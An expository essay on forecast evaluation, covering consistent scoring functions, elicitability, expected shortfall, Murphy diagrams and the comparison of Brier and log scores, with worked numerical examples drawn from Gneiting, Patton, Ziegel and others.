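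In 1985, the meteorologists Murphy and Daan proposed giving forecasters a "directive", such as to forecast the mean, and evaluating them with a measure that is lowest on average for those who follow it. Gneiting developed this into a rule that the evaluator should either announce the loss in advance, so that forecasters can work out which number minimizes it, or name the quantity wanted and use only losses that are consistent for it. He considers the common practice of requesting a forecast without doing either, and then applying some loss, "not a meaningful endeavor".

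### A simulation in which the best-informed forecaster loses

Gneiting supports this conclusion with a simulation of an asset's daily value. Each day's value y is the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The variance is 0.05 plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance plus 0.20 times the previous day's value, so high values tend to follow high values. The long-run average value is 1.

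Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the process and the current v, and predicts v, the true mean for that day. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The table gives their average losses over 100,000 days. Absolute percentage error is |y − p|/y and relative error is |y − p|/p, where p is the prediction. Both are written as fractions, so 1.00 means 100%.

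| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, tailoring her prediction to each loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician has clearly the lowest squared error. The optimist and the pessimist know nothing about the day being forecast, yet both beat her on other measures. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than she does and a percentage error about one-eighteenth of hers, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

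Predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and squared normal draws are so skewed that their median is only 0.455v. On a day when v is 1, predicting the median gives an expected absolute error of 0.857. The statistician's prediction of 1 is above the median and the pessimist's 0.05 is below it, which raises their expected errors to 0.968 and 0.962 respectively.

Percentage error divides by the outcome, which is often close to zero here. On such days the error is roughly p/y, so the average is nearly proportional to the prediction. The optimist predicts 100 times as much as the pessimist, so his percentage error is about 100 times as large. The expected percentage error is infinite for every positive prediction, because the average of 1/y is infinite. Another run of 100,000 days could produce very different figures, though tiny predictions would still do best.

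Relative error divides the absolute error by the prediction instead, which favors high predictions. Dividing the optimist's absolute error of 4.35 by 5 gives 0.87, while dividing the pessimist's 0.96 by 0.05 gives about 19.

The last row of the table shows the statistician's results if she learns the loss in advance. She now predicts 0.455v for absolute error and 2.366v for relative error. For percentage error she predicts 0.0000000001 every day, which gives an error of almost exactly 100% each time, still far lower than that of any sensible forecast. She has the lowest loss in every column, although she knows no more about the quantity she is predicting than before.

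The effect does not depend on a strange distribution. If an outcome is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20, as in the earlier example, four losses have four different best predictions:

| Prediction | Best under | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | absolute percentage error | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| 3 | absolute error | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| 6 | squared error | 1.84 | 0.93 |
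| 20 | relative error | 7.53 | 0.70 |

Gneiting's general explanation is that multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best prediction in the same way as multiplying each outcome's probability by that weight. Percentage error is absolute error with a weight of 1/y, so the outcomes 1 and 2 have 70% of the total weight and the weighted median is 2. Squaring the percentage error would lower the best prediction further, to about 1.5. Relative error equals y times |1/p − 1/y|, so the weights are proportional to y, and the outcome 20 has two thirds of the total.

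A company that selects sales forecasts by percentage error will therefore tend to choose forecasts that are too low. Since percentage error is common in business, Gneiting advises organizations to reconsider whether it suits them.

### Consistent losses and elicitable quantities

Let T(F) be the quantity that the evaluator wants to know about a distribution F, such as its mean. A loss L is consistent for T if

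E_F[L(Y, T(F))] ≤ E_F[L(Y, p)]

for every prediction p and every distribution F in some stated class. It is strictly consistent if T(F) is the only prediction that reaches the minimum. The word "strictly" matters, because a loss that is always zero is consistent for everything. The class of distributions matters too. If the variance is infinite, every prediction has an infinite expected squared error, so squared error cannot single out the mean. A quantity is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it.

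Squared error is only one of infinitely many losses that are consistent for the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, these are exactly the losses of the form

L(y, p) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p),

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Statisticians call them Bregman losses. To picture one, draw the curve φ and its tangent at the prediction p. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at the outcome y.

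If μ is the mean of Y, averaging the formula over Y and subtracting its value at p = μ gives

E[L(Y, p)] − E[L(Y, μ)] = φ(μ) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(μ − p) = L(μ, p).

A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this difference is never negative, which proves consistency. The difference also shows that the excess loss from predicting p instead of the mean μ equals the loss p would have if the outcome were exactly μ. For squared error, this is (μ − p)².

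Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. For positive outcomes, φ(t) = −log t gives

L(y, p) = y/p − log(y/p) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of outcome to prediction. Economists use it to score forecasts of market volatility under the name QLIKE, and doubling it gives the Gamma deviance that Fissler and colleagues used for insurance claims. If the outcome is 2, a prediction of 1 has a loss of 0.307 and a prediction of 3 only 0.072. Economists have often assumed that such asymmetric losses must lead forecasters to shade their predictions away from the mean. As Patton stresses, this need not be so. Apart from rescaling, squared error is the only symmetric Bregman loss, yet the mean is the best prediction under all of them.

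Quantiles have an equally large family. For the α-quantile, the consistent losses have the form

L(y, p) = (1{y ≤ p} − α)(g(p) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases, and 1{y ≤ p} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the prediction and 0 otherwise. With g(t) = t this is the ordinary quantile loss. An increasing transformation keeps the outcomes in the same order, so it does not change which of them is the median. One can therefore measure absolute error on a logarithmic scale and still be asking for the median. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, by contrast, has a best prediction of 3.4 for the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, instead of the mean of 6.

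### Quantities without a loss of their own

Naming a quantity is of little use if no loss is strictly consistent for it. The best-known example is expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk, in finance. A bank's or insurer's value at risk is a high quantile of what it may have to pay out, such as the amount that its payouts will exceed in only 10% of years. Its expected shortfall is the average payout in those worst 10% of years, so unlike value at risk it reflects how large those payouts are. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013), the committee that sets international banking standards was considering switching from value at risk to expected shortfall in 2012.

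Gneiting proved that conditional value at risk is not elicitable. His argument works with two simple businesses:

- Business A pays out 0 with probability 90%, 10 with probability 5% and 30 with probability 5%.
- Business B pays out 15 with probability 90% and 20 with probability 10%.

In both businesses, the worst tenth of outcomes averages 20. Suppose a coin toss decides which business the insurer will own. In the worst tenth of the combined outcomes, a quarter are 30, half are 20 and a quarter are 15, so the average is 21.25.

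If a strictly consistent loss existed, a prediction of 20 would minimize its expected value for both A and B. The expected loss under the coin toss is the average of those two expected losses, so 20 would minimize that as well. But the correct prediction for the coin toss is 21.25, so no such loss exists. The variance has no strictly consistent loss for the same reason. An outcome that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have a variance of zero, but a coin toss between them has a variance of ¼.

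Analysts can still test whether a series of shortfall forecasts is compatible with what happened, but Ziegel notes that such tests cannot directly rank competing forecasters.

A forecast of the variance can be scored if the forecaster also reports the mean. No loss for the variance alone is lowest on average at the correct value, but Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021), in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, point out that there is such a loss for the mean and variance together. The variance is determined by two ordinary means, those of Y and Y². If a forecaster reports a mean m and a variance v, the loss (y − m)² + (y² − v − m²)² is lowest on average when both are correct.

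The same approach works for the pair of value at risk and conditional value at risk, one of several pairs that Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, study. To see why, let q be the reported α-quantile and define

h(q, y) = q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − α).

The expected value of h is lowest when q is the true α-quantile, and that lowest value is the conditional value at risk. For business A and α = 0.9, a correct q of 5 gives an expected h of 20, and an incorrect q of 15 gives 22.5. If the reported conditional value at risk, e, is positive, one can use the loss h(q, y)/e + log e. For any given q, the e that minimizes the expected loss is the expected value of h, so the expected loss is lowest when both q and e are correct. But the loss combines errors in the two numbers, so a forecaster with the better estimate of conditional value at risk can still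 get a worse score because of a poor quantile.

Another way out is to ask for a different quantity. Risk managers often want a "coherent" measure, which among other things never assigns two pooled portfolios more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Ziegel showed that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, the only elicitable ones are certain expectiles. The τ-expectile of Y is the number x at which

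τ E[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The expectile at τ = ½ is the mean. Statisticians had complained that expectiles lack an intuitive meaning, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, gave them one based on taxation. Suppose an investor can buy a business that will return 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20 with equal probability. If the state takes half of any profit but gives no tax relief for a loss, the most she should pay is the expectile at τ = ⅓, which is 4.44, compared with a mean return of 6.

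### Consistent losses can disagree about imperfect forecasts

All strictly consistent losses for the mean agree that the true mean is the best prediction. They need not agree on which of two wrong predictions is better. Suppose the true mean is 2, and two models predict 1 and 3.1. The excess loss L(μ, p) is

| Prediction | Excess squared error | Excess under y/p − log(y/p) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 − 1)² = 1 | 2/1 − log(2/1) − 1 = 0.307 |
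| 3.1 | (2 − 3.1)² = 1.21 | 2/3.1 − log(2/3.1) − 1 = 0.083 |

Squared error is lower for the prediction of 1, which is closer to the true mean of 2. The ratio loss is much lower for 3.1, because 1 is half the true mean while 3.1 is about one and a half times as large. Being asked to predict the mean is no reason to prefer either ranking of the two predictions, and more data would only confirm both rankings.

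The conflict would not arise if both predictions were on the same side of the mean. For example, when the true mean is 2, any consistent loss for the mean rates a prediction of 3.1 at least as good as one of 4. This property is called order sensitivity. Fissler and Ziegel warn that strict consistency alone justifies comparing two forecasts only if one of them is the true value.

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) describes a case in which the choice of loss cannot change the ranking. If two forecasters each report exactly the right quantity given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster has the lower expected loss under every strictly consistent loss, unless the extra knowledge never changes the forecast. This is because the better-informed forecaster could always have copied the other. In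 the earlier barometer example, predicting 80% or 20% according to the barometer therefore has a lower expected loss than always predicting 50%, under any strictly consistent loss.

Patton divides this ideal situation into three conditions. One forecaster's information must contain the other's, the models must have the correct form, and their parameters must be free of estimation error. He shows that reversals can occur if any one of these conditions fails. His examples use losses with φ(t) = (2/a²)e^(at), which approach squared error as a approaches zero. Errors at high values get more weight when a is positive, and errors at low values get more when a is negative.

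In a simple example of separate information, an outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a regular part that is equally likely to be −1 or 1, a crisis that subtracts 5 with probability 5%, and normal noise with variance 1. One forecaster sees the regular part in advance, and the other sees whether there will be a crisis. Both make the best possible use of what they see.

| Forecaster | Expected squared error | Expected loss with a = ½ |
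|---|---|---|
| Sees the regular part | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| Sees the crisis | 2.00 | 2.12 |

Crises produce low values, so foreseeing them matters less when the loss emphasizes high ones.

To study estimation error, Patton simulated a monthly series that depends on its last five values. A model using all five had the right form but more parameters to estimate from only 36 months of data. It did better than a model using two past values under squared error and similar losses, where the loss parameter a is near zero, but worse once a was more than about 0.4 from zero. To study incorrect models, he compared two crude rules on the same series. Repeating the last value did better when a was near zero, and averaging the last two did better when a was further from zero.

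A forecaster whose model is wrong also needs to know which loss will be used before making any prediction. Suppose Y = X² plus noise, X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. By Patton's formulas, the best line is 2x under squared error, 4x − 3 when a = ¼, and x + 0.75 when a = −½. If the forecaster had allowed for a curve, all three losses would have led to the same curve. A forecaster who uses a line and knows only that the target is the mean can't tell which line to submit.

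Real comparisons seldom meet all three conditions, so Patton regards sensitivity to the loss as the norm. He compared forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff did better than the professional forecasters, who did slightly better than the consumers in the Michigan survey. The consumers did better than the professionals when a exceeded 0.5. None of the differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the true ranking depends on the loss. Still, an analyst with these 136 quarters of data could have ranked either the professionals or the consumers higher, depending on the loss used.

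### Murphy diagrams

Instead of trying one loss after another, one can check all consistent losses at once. Ehm and colleagues proved that every consistent loss for the mean is a weighted average of very simple ones, which they call elementary scores. There is one for each threshold θ:

- L_θ(y, p) = |y − θ|, if θ lies between the prediction and the outcome
- L_θ(y, p) = 0, otherwise

An elementary score thus penalizes a prediction only for being on the wrong side of θ, which is also the only error that matters to an investor deciding whether to pay θ for an uncertain return y. Choosing a Bregman loss means choosing a weight φ″(θ) for each threshold θ. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the ratio loss weights them by 1/θ², which emphasizes low thresholds.

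This explains the reversal between the predictions of 1 and 3.1. When the true mean is 2, the prediction of 1 has an excess elementary score of 2 − θ for thresholds between 1 and 2, and none elsewhere. The prediction of 3.1 has an excess of θ − 2 for thresholds between 2 and 3.1. Equal weights favor the prediction of 1 because its range of error is shorter, while weights of 1/θ² favor the prediction of 3.1 because they give more weight to thresholds below 2.

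To compare two forecasters on real data, the analyst plots each one's average elementary score against the threshold θ. Ehm and colleagues named this plot a Murphy diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar plots for probability forecasts in 1977. The area under each curve is half the MSE. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster dominates, meaning it does at least as well under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better under some consistent losses.

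The number of thresholds to check is finite. For forecasts of the mean, it is enough to compare the curves at each prediction and just below it, because the difference between them is a straight line between neighboring predictions. For quantiles, the elementary score is 1 − α if y ≤ θ < p, α if p ≤ θ < y, and zero otherwise.

Ehm and colleagues applied the method to several data sets:

| Comparison | Cases | Result |
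|---|---|---|
| US inflation: professional forecasters and the Michigan survey | 129 quarters | The curves cross. Professionals do better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones. |
| US recessions: professional forecasters and a model based on interest rates | 186 quarters | Professionals do better at every threshold. |
| Wind speed at a power plant, 90% quantile: a model that tracks changes in wind regime and a simpler one | 5,136 hours | The more elaborate model does better. |
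| World events: ten forecasters, in artificial data modeled on a public forecasting survey | 21 events | Only 3 of the 45 pairs have a clear winner under every consistent loss. |

The inflation curves may cross because the Michigan survey better matched a series of high inflation rates up to 1992. In the recession comparison, the professionals had news from within the quarter that the model lacked. This is close to the ideal case in which one forecaster has more information than the other, so the ranking is stable.

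Because of sampling error, a curve in a Murphy diagram that is lower everywhere in the sample need not be lower everywhere in the population, and two curves can cross by chance. The 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold in the inflation comparison and excluded it only at low thresholds in the recession comparison. These bands are valid for only one threshold at a time, so an analyst who checks hundreds of thresholds is too likely to find a significant difference by chance. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, Barendse and Patton (2021) developed a test that covers a family of losses together. In their simulations it remained reliable in realistic samples, while existing methods became unreliable as the number of losses grew.

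### Several users and several measures

Patton draws a stricter conclusion than Gneiting. He argues that evaluators should announce the specific loss they will use, not just the quantity to be predicted. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are rewarded for their performance. Forecasting competitions on the website Kaggle already work this way.

However, announcing a loss does not make it suitable. A forecaster who knows that percentage error will decide the prize may submit almost zero every day, because such forecasts can score well on that measure. Sometimes the relevant loss is unknown, so the evaluator cannot announce it. A national weather service, for example, has many kinds of users, and companies may keep their costs confidential. Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams for such cases.

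Practitioners instead recommend reporting several measures. The forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin made this one of their principles for organizations in 2007. A real forecast serves several purposes, and choosing a single loss would ignore most of them. A retailer, for example, may use the same demand forecast to set a budget, decide how much to stock and plan deliveries.

Gneiting accepts the advice provided all the measures are consistent for the same quantity. Several Bregman losses can then show whether a model's advantage is confined to high or low values. If the models were perfect and their information nested, the extra measures would not change the ranking, although some detect differences with less data than others. Gneiting cites a recommendation to use the ratio loss for volatility forecasts because it needs less data to detect differences. When these conditions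 don't hold, Patton cautions against averaging the results, because an average can hide a model's clear advantage under the loss a particular user cares about.

If the purposes require different quantities, each needs its own forecast. When demand is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20, the retailer needs 6 for the budget but should stock 4 if its costs are those of the earlier shopkeeper. A compromise forecast of 5 would be wrong for both purposes. Gneiting therefore proposes that competitions with several target quantities let participants submit a separate forecast for each.

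The US Census Bureau faced this problem when it planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures of accuracy, including the root MSE and the mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting said it was impossible to design estimates that minimize both, and suggested that the bureau's leadership tell its scientists which quantity to aim for.

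## Scoring predicted probabilities: the Brier score and the log score

If an outcome can only be 0 or 1, its mean is the probability that it will be 1, so any loss that is strictly consistent for the mean has its lowest expected value at the true probability. The two most common losses of this kind are the Brier score and the log score, which can rank two imperfect predictions differently.

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". His formula covers events with any number of categories. On each of n occasions, the forecaster gives a probability fᵢⱼ to each category j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. The score is

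P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)².

The multi-category Brier score ranges from 0, for a forecaster who always gave probability 1 to what happened, to 2, for one who always gave probability 1 to something else. If the only categories are rain and no rain, an error in the chance of rain implies an equal error in the chance of no rain, so this formula counts every squared error twice. The binary form introduced earlier counts it once and ranges from 0 to 1. Published scores for yes-or-no events can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they use different forms.

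Brier illustrated the formula with ten daily rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten days. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42, one who said 20% every day 0.44, and one who ruled out rain every day 0.60. The binary form halves these four scores to 0.095, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.30. A forecaster who cannot tell wet days from dry ones therefore does better by stating the long-run frequency than by always predicting the more likely outcome with certainty. All Brier scores below use the binary form.

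### Strictly proper scores

Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the report. The first term is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the report equals the true probability. If q is instead the probability the forecaster believes, the same algebra shows that reporting it honestly minimizes the loss the forecaster expects.

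Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They attribute the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

Absolute error fails this test. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p, so the lowest point is at one end. At q = 0.3, reporting the true probability gives 0.42 and reporting 0 gives 0.30. The forecaster does best by reporting 0 whenever the event is less likely than not, and 1 whenever it is more likely than not. At exactly q = ½, as Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out, every report has the same expected absolute error of ½. This follows from the rule that absolute error is lowest at the median, because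 the median of an outcome that is 0 with probability 70% is 0. Choosing among probability models by MAE therefore favors models that round their probabilities to yes or no.

Another possible score, the average probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, equals one minus the MAE for yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this "linear score" is also improper for continuous outcomes, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely values. The share of correct yes-or-no calls is proper but not strictly proper. It never rewards a forecaster for misreporting a probability, but it gives a report of 51% the same score as a report of 99%.

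A strictly proper score can stop being proper when an analyst rescales it. Weather services often convert the Brier score to a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's score divided by that of a reference, such as always predicting the long-run frequency. Suppose the reference forecast is 30%, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% will be judged on a single forecast. The reference's squared error will be 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers gives an error more than five times as much weight when the event does not happen, so the forecaster maximizes the expected skill score by reporting about 16%. Gneiting and Raftery note that this incentive to hedge becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

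Properness also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, studied risk-averse and risk-seeking forecasters. Under the Brier score, risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards equal probabilities, and risk-seeking forecasters move theirs towards 0 and 1. He cites an early example in which a person who believed an event was 90% likely did best to report about 64%. In his own calculations, the distortion was small in many situations, and the log score was usually the least affected.

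### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Forecasters often give the same probability on many occasions, so we can compare that probability with how often the event happened. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 100 occasions and the event happens on 70 of them, then says 20% on another 100 and it happens on 30. The average squared error in the first group is 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. It is the same in the second group, so the Brier score over all 200 forecasts is 0.22.

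To see where the 0.22 comes from, let group k contain nₖ forecasts of pₖ, let oₖ be the share of them that turned out to be events, and let o be the share of events among all n cases. Then

Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The proof applies the formula for the expected score within each group, with oₖ in place of q, so the average squared error in group k is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over all groups is the variance of the outcomes within groups, which equals the total variance, o(1 − o), minus the variance between groups. Meteorologists call the average of (pₖ − oₖ)² reliability, the variance between groups resolution, and the total variance uncertainty.

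| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Resolution | How far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | How variable the outcomes are | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Brier score | Reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22 |

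A low reliability term is good, despite its name, and the term is zero when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. This forecaster could have scored 0.21 by saying 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%. Someone who said 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.25, because such forecasts have no resolution.

Brier made the same point in 1950. He wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster used each probability. His own series of 85 rain forecasts showed poorer agreement but still separated wet periods from dry ones. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale, but it rained after just 7% of the forecasts below 20%.

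The split also shows whether recalibration can remove the excess risk. In the earlier barometer example, the model that predicted 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20% had a reliability term of 0.01, which was all of its excess risk, so relabeling its two predictions would remove that risk entirely. The model that always predicted 50% had a reliability term of zero and an excess risk of 0.09. Relabeling its single prediction could not reduce that risk, which came from not using the barometer.

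With real data, small groups make forecasts look less calibrated than they are. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 80% a hundred times and 20% a hundred times, chance alone produces an average reliability term of 0.0016. With ten forecasts in each group, the average is 0.016, more than the 0.01 that a true error of ten percentage points produced above. If a model never repeats a prediction, each group contains one forecast and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Analysts therefore pool nearby predictions, for instance by tenths, which makes the split only approximate.

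### A low Brier score can hide poor calibration

Since the Brier score is a sum, one cannot tell from a low total how large the reliability term is. Hoessly shows this with simulations in which he knows every patient's true risk. One set of risks comes from a model of osteoporosis fitted to a US health survey, in which 7% of people had the condition. The true risks had a median score of 0.054 over many simulated samples. Adding ten percentage points to every patient's risk raised the score only to 0.064.

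The inflated predictions average about 17%, more than twice the true rate. Yet their Brier score is about the same as the 0.065 of a null model, which assigns everyone the average risk of 7% and is perfectly calibrated. Their score is also far below the 0.168 for perfect predictions of smoking, because Brier scores tend to be low when an event is rare.

The direction of the errors does not affect the Brier score. When true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions equal to those risks scored 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every prediction raised the score to 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. The random changes left the average prediction correct, but adding 0.1 to every prediction overstated the average risk by nearly ten percentage points. A hospital that planned its beds from those overstated risks would have too many. Hoessly recommends checking calibration separately,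 by comparing the average prediction with the average outcome and by plotting observed frequencies against predicted probabilities.

A high score also doesn't show that a model is poor. The 0.166 above is the score for predicting every true risk exactly. In small samples, such predictions can even score worse than the null model, as they did in about 6% of Hoessly's simulations with 300 patients and true risks spread between 0 and 20%. A score of exactly 0 requires every prediction to be 0 or 1 and correct. In medical data, Hoessly considers this a more likely sign of overfitting or a mistake than of a perfect model.

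### The case for the Brier score

The Brier score for a single forecast is at most 1. Among 1,000 forecasts, one very bad forecast or mistyped outcome therefore changes the average by at most 0.001. This bound also limits the standard error, since no single case can have a very large loss.

The Brier score's excess loss, (p − q)², depends only on the distance between the reported probability p and the true probability q. A ten-point error adds 0.01 whether the true probability is 10% or 50%, and whether the report is too high or too low. Savage showed in 1971 that, for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is essentially the only proper score whose excess loss is symmetric, meaning that it is the same for reporting p when the truth is q as for reporting q when the truth is p. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, called this property neutrality and, as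 Bickel reports, proved that the Brier score is the only scoring rule that satisfies it.

Neutrality matters when two forecasters disagree and nobody knows who is right. If one says 10%, the other says 25%, and one of them is right, the other's expected excess loss under the Brier score is 0.0225 either way. Under the log score, the excess loss is 0.072 for saying 25% when the truth is 10%, but 0.092 for saying 10% when the truth is 25%. A critic can reply that this difference is desirable, because underestimating a rare danger is often worse than overestimating it. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes the Brier score's symmetry as a failure to discriminate between overestimates and underestimates of the same size.

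Another common argument for the Brier score is that it splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. According to *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, a summary of research by critics of the Brier score, this is the main reason for the score's popularity. It is a weak argument against the log score, which splits in the same way. For the 200 forecasts above, the log score is 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639, where the terms have the same meanings as before. The Brier version is easier to calculate and explain.

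### The case for the log score

The log score is minus the logarithm, here the natural logarithm, of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event with probability q and forecast p, its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope in p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is negative below p = q, zero at p = q and positive above it, so the log score is strictly proper too.

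The two scores differ most when a forecaster gave a low probability to something that then happened:

| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of one in a thousand gets a Brier score only slightly worse than one who gave it one in a hundred. Under the log score, each further tenfold reduction in the forecast probability adds 2.3 to the penalty, without limit. In terms of the Murphy diagrams described earlier, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

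With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the first of three candidates wins an election. Ann had given the candidates 50%, 50% and 0%, and Ben had given them 45%, 28% and 27%. Ann gave the winner the higher probability and has the better log score, 0.69 against 0.80. But Ben has the better score on Brier's many-category measure, 0.45 against 0.50, because it also depends on how each of them divided the remaining probability. Bickel observes that students who answer exam questions with probabilities would probably find such a result unfair.

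Gneiting and Raftery regard the principle as open to debate. Atmospheric scientists often want to give credit for probability placed close to what happened, such as on 9 mm of rain when 10 mm fell, and the log score gives none. The Brier score has the same limitation if it treats amounts of rain as unordered categories. One can instead calculate a Brier score for whether the rainfall stays below each possible threshold and add up the results, which gives the loss described earlier for sets of AI weather maps.

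A forecaster's log scores add up to minus the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the whole sequence of outcomes. If Ann averages 0.60 over 200 events and Ben 0.65, their totals differ by 10, so Ann assigned the observed sequence a probability e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high as Ben did. An observer who is initially undecided between their forecasts can use this ratio to update by Bayes' rule. Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit probability models, chooses the model with the lowest average log score on the training data.

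The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1952 paper (*Rational Decisions*, reprinted in 1992) as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, and mentioned its connection with information theory. In that theory, an event with probability 1/8 carries three bits of information, because log₂ 8 = 3. The expected log score is the average information in the outcome plus an excess, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the cost of using p instead of q:

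q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

### A one-in-ten event

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argued that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. His example is an event with a true probability of 10% and two forecasters, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%.

| Prediction | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | infinite |
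| 0.10 (the truth) | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.398 |

If the true probability of an event is 10%, a forecast of 0 has a lower expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, since 0 is ten points from the truth and 25% is fifteen. Jewson called the forecast of 0 "a disaster", because it declares impossible something that happens one time in ten, whereas 25% is merely imprecise. He thought people judge small probabilities by their ratios, not their differences. The Brier score also favours 0 when the true probability is one in a thousand and the other forecast is one in 400. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* gives a milder case, with a true probability of 4% and forecasts of 0 and 10%.

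Defenders of the Brier score can answer that a forecaster who knows the true probability is 10% has no reason to report 0, because reporting 10% gives the lowest expected value under both scores. Jewson's warning that the Brier score encourages forecasts of zero is therefore wrong for a forecaster who can report any number, but it can be right for an analyst who must choose among flawed models. Hoessly grants that 25% may seem better to human judgment in this example, but still considers the Brier score reliable for comparing models on the same data.

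The two scores also disagree about small predictions above 0, for which the log score's loss is finite. The log score favors 25% over every prediction below about 2.3%, while the Brier score favors any prediction between 0 and 25% over 25%. Which ranking is right depends on how much harm false certainty would do. A dam operator who hears "no chance of a flood" may take no precautions, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would probably act the same way on a forecast of 0 or 10%. Jewson limits his argument to users who do not know in advance what they will have to decide, because users who do know can compare forecasts by the decisions they would lead to.

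An overconfident forecaster's average log score can look excellent for a long time. Jewson wrote that the likelihood favors the forecast of 25% in all samples, but this is true only of samples in which the event happens at least once. In ten cases there is a 35% chance that it never happens, and the forecaster who always says 0 then has a perfect log score. The first time the event happens, that forecaster's average becomes infinite and stays infinite.

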